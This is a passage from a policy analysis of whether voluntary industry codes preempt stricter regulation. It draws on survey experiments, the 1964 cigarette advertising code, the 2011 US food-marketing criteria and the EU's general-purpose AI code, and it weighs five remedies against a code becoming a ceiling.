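A voluntary code can also spare companies from having to do more by persuading people that a law is unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with voters, activists and government officials, groups that press for environmental rules.

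They asked whether the US government should adopt a particular law, and also described voluntary action by companies and asked whether it should still do so. In one scenario the whole industry took part, and in another only half of it. Some people read about a modest pledge and others about an ambitious one. The Malhotra and colleagues supplement gives the wording:

| Issue | Proposed law | Modest pledge | Ambitious pledge |
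|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Cars | 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines where birds are at risk | Ban | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
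| Neonics (insecticides that may harm bees) | Ban | Free training for farmers | Training, and no sales for crops that attract bees |

Some of the modest pledges required almost nothing new. The car pledge was close to the existing legal standard, which averaged 38 to 39 miles per gallon.

One might expect the activists to resist such offers. One sample consisted of 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, who answered in late 2013. For another, the researchers emailed 10,710 people who had signed a petition urging Congress to act on climate change, and 16% clicked through.

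Relatively modest pledges made all three groups less likely to want the stricter law, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. This is worrying for industry codes because trade associations usually aim to sign up everyone at a level the least willing member will accept. However, the survey presented each pledge as something companies would really do, and people may be more sceptical of a real code.

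A later attempt to repeat the result found much less. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, people who read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste were no less likely to support a bottle deposit law. The second was about neonics, where Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect. Support for regulation rose by about three points on a 100-point scale when people were told about Walmart's efforts to protect bees.

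Kim and colleagues think the effect was small because people drew two conclusions that influenced their support for a law in opposite ways. Those who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support for one. They also thought the bee problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support.

Those two experiments tested single companies, so they do not contradict a finding that was strongest for whole industries. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole-industry test and found no effect in the full sample. Among people who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points, and the drop was only marginally significant. A drop that small would matter only when opinion is closely divided.

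Evidence from Switzerland is also mixed. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), an experiment built around a national referendum, found the effect its title describes. But *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) found that offering people a climate-friendly investment shortly before a vote on a climate law did not reduce their support for the law, and a British replication gave similar results. The second study is less relevant to codes because it concerns what people do with their own money.

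Public criticism of a weak code may not generate much demand for law either. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults about retailers' pledges on plastic packaging and car importers' pledges on emissions. Some read only about the pledges, while others also read an accusation that the pledges were greenwashing, meaning that they exaggerated the environmental benefit. The accusation made people think less of the pledges but changed their views on legislation only modestly.

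Voters may therefore matter less than the other groups in the original study. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the tests on activists, who decide whether to campaign for a law, or on officials, who decide whether to draft one. An official with many problems has good reason to move on from one that an industry seems to be handling.

### The 1964 cigarette advertising code

In January 1964, the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then proposed requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in cigarette advertisements. Within a month of the agency's hearings, the nine major manufacturers announced a code for their advertising. *Time* called the code a clear attempt to forestall the FTC's controls, or at least soften them.

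The code was stricter in some ways than many later ones. According to EBSCO's account, the industry hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to administer it and let him fine companies up to $100,000. The code prohibited positive health claims and advertising aimed at people under 21. But cigarette companies could still advertise during evening television programmes that families watched together, because those programmes were not aimed at the young. The food pledge left the same gap decades later.

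Congress passed its own law in 1965, which required a mild warning on cigarette packs. Proto (2015) reports that compromises needed to pass the bill removed any other restriction on advertising, leaving advertising to the industry's code. The law also barred federal agencies and states from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969, so the FTC's proposal for advertisements never took effect.

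Tobacco companies had powerful allies in Congress and might have got the same bargain without a code, but the code let those allies argue that somebody was already dealing with advertising. Cigarette commercials stayed on American television until January 1971, almost seven years after the companies announced the code.

### The 2011 food marketing criteria

Companies can also offer a code in place of a stricter text. In April 2011 four US agencies proposed voluntary nutrition guidelines for food marketed to children. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission Concerning the Interagency Working Group* (2011) justified them by noting that obesity among children aged two to 11 had more than doubled in three decades.

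In July the food industry's advertising initiative announced its first shared criteria, replacing the limits that each member had set for itself. MediaPost's trade press report *Industry Unveils New Marketing-to-Kids Standards* judged that the criteria were clearly meant as an alternative to the agencies' proposal. The same month, the initiative's parent body, the Council of Better Business Bureaus, also filed its *General Comments and Comments on the Proposed Nutrition Principles and Marketing Definitions* (2011) in the agencies' consultation.

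For sodium, the agencies proposed a limit of 210 milligrams per serving by 2016, falling to 140 by 2021. The industry's limit for a typical breakfast cereal was 290 milligrams, which is 38% above the agencies' first limit and more than twice the second. The industry's text was weaker but just as precise, so critics could check a company's cereal against either one by reading the box.

The industry had some points in its favour. Its criteria applied from the end of 2013, before the agencies' first target date. A campaigner who testified to Congress in support of the federal version called the industry's calorie limits reasonable, though she objected that companies had written the standards in private. The federal version would also have been voluntary, so companies could have ignored it, and a weaker standard can do more good if companies follow it.

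In December 2011 Congress required the agencies to analyse the costs and benefits before finishing the guidelines, and they never finished them. The industry had lobbied hard against the proposal, so the code was not the only cause. But the code let members of Congress block the guidelines and still say that a common standard was on its way, when blocking them would otherwise have left every company using its own definition of healthy food.

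Public opinion played little part in this. A government could face strong demand for tougher rules and still drop them once it has an acceptable substitute, so opinion surveys cannot detect when a code has become the most that companies do.

### When a code comes before a stricter law

Several codes have led to stricter rules. The British code on payment scams came before mandatory refunds, and AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks came before California's SB 53, which requires such documents. The cigarette code came before a ban on broadcast advertising. A code can help bring about a law by showing that a measure is practicable, and companies already paying to comply have a reason to want their competitors bound too.

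These examples probably make codes look better than they are, because codes that led to laws are easier to find. A law's history mentions the code that came before it, but there is no such history when officials decide a code is good enough and never draft a law.

The two outcomes can also be stages of the same process. An observer would have called the cigarette code a ceiling in 1968 and a first step in 1971. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which presents a theoretical model of how firms, activists and regulators interact, similarly implies that letting firms regulate themselves saves administrative costs but causes delay. A government that commissions a code therefore needs to know how long the delay will last and what will end it.

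In the scam case, regulators could see that customers of banks outside the code recovered far less of their money. In the cigarette case, the bar on requiring warnings in advertising was about to lapse in 1969, so the FTC revived its proposal and the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, proposed to ban cigarette commercials. This forced Congress to decide, and it chose the ban.

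### Which way the EU's AI code points

The EU code for general-purpose AI models is legally a minimum. It has no equivalent of section 49, since signatories accept that following the code is not conclusive evidence that they have obeyed the AI Act. A company that found a serious risk outside the code would still have to reduce it.

In practice, the code could still become the most that companies do, because following it is the easiest way to show compliance and the Commission checks signatories mainly against it. A compliance team with a limited budget will spend it on what the regulator will ask about. The effect should be strongest where the text is most exact, because companies can see how much is enough. For example, a company that used to give outside testers 30 business days can now cite the code's suggested 20 if it wants to cut back.

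Other parts of the code make it less likely to become the most that companies do. It requires model evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", so the standard should rise as methods improve. Each company also sets its own level of acceptable risk, so the code gives them no common figure to settle on, although this weakens the commitments in other respects.

The code has also taken the place of common rules for every provider, which the Commission no longer needed to write once it had found the code adequate. This resembles the American food episode, except that independent experts wrote the EU text and nobody had published a stricter alternative.

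Companies can rely on the code only until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, which would carry a legal presumption of compliance, a stronger protection than the code offers. If the standards committees write a standard weaker than the code, companies would have a good reason to switch to it, so the Commission should compare the two before accepting the standard.

Little evidence suggests that voluntary AI commitments have satisfied the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people on average preferred authority over AI to be governmental rather than private. Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference. The survey can't show whether demand for government rules would have been higher without the companies' promises.

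### Five remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct way to keep a code from becoming a legal ceiling is a general duty that still applies to companies that follow the code, as under Australia's new law. Following the code would count in a company's favour but would not prove that it had met the duty, so a regulator could still act on a risk that the company knew about and the code omitted. The Online Safety Act Network recommended a duty of care to the Australian government, arguing that it forces companies to run safer systems and that a competent, well-resourced regulator can stop them from avoiding their responsibilities.

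The drawback of a general duty, as Smith describes, is that a company can no longer be sure it has done enough. A small company may close a service or delete too much to be safe. If the regulator does not enforce the duty beyond the code, companies can still treat the code as the most they need to do. Wright and Woods both favour the duty of care, but they told the Lords committee that Ofcom had used it cautiously.

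A scheduled review, such as the EU plans for its AI code, lets the regulator raise the minimum as technology and evidence change. But reviews take staff, and Ofcom told the Lords committee that its duties to consult, gather evidence and respect human rights limit how fast it can work. In the parliamentary briefing *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) does not expect the Act to be fully in force until mid-2027, almost four years after it passed. A regulator still writing its first codes has few staff free to improve them. A review also gives companies a chance to ask for a less demanding code, as the large platforms did when the EU turned its disinformation code into a code of conduct.

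An expiry date is harder to ignore because doing nothing has a consequence. The lapse of the 1965 cigarette provision shows that an expiry date can force a decision the industry would rather postpone. If the whole code expires without a replacement, however, companies gain from delay. It would be safer to let only the safe harbour expire. The code's measures would stay in place, but after three years, for example, following them would no longer guarantee compliance unless the regulator had renewed the guarantee. A busy regulator may still renew every guarantee without reviewing the code, especially if several expire together.

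A rule against lowering protections answers the 5Rights Foundation's fear more directly. When a code takes effect, a company would have to keep any safeguard that already exceeded the code's requirements, or replace that safeguard with one at least as good. This would treat careful companies worse than careless ones. A developer that gave its testers 30 days would have to keep doing so, while a competitor that had given five would need to give only the required 20. Companies would learn not to try generous safeguards that they might be unable to withdraw. Some safeguards are also worth withdrawing, such as a filter that deletes too many lawful posts. The rule would work better if a company could drop a safeguard after publishing its reasons and giving the regulator time to object.

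The last remedy is to tie a threshold to the best current practice, so that the minimum rises whenever a leading company improves. Japan's Top Runner programme has done this for the energy efficiency of appliances since the late 1990s. Officials base a target on the most efficient product on the market and give every manufacturer several years to reach it. An AI code could require each company to give outside testers at least as much time as the best quarter of developers gave the year before, and the regulator could publish that figure annually. This rule would pass the five tests while allowing the threshold to change each year.

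This works for things that people can measure, and energy use is much easier to measure than the quality of a risk assessment. Without a number, an outsider can't tell whether a company has met the "state of the art". Companies may also hold back improvements if each one becomes an obligation for the whole industry, although a leading company might welcome the extra cost to its rivals. And the best practice in an industry can be poor. A code tied to the best existing AI safety frameworks would have improved every framework that SaferAI scored, but it would have left out almost half of what the researchers looked for.
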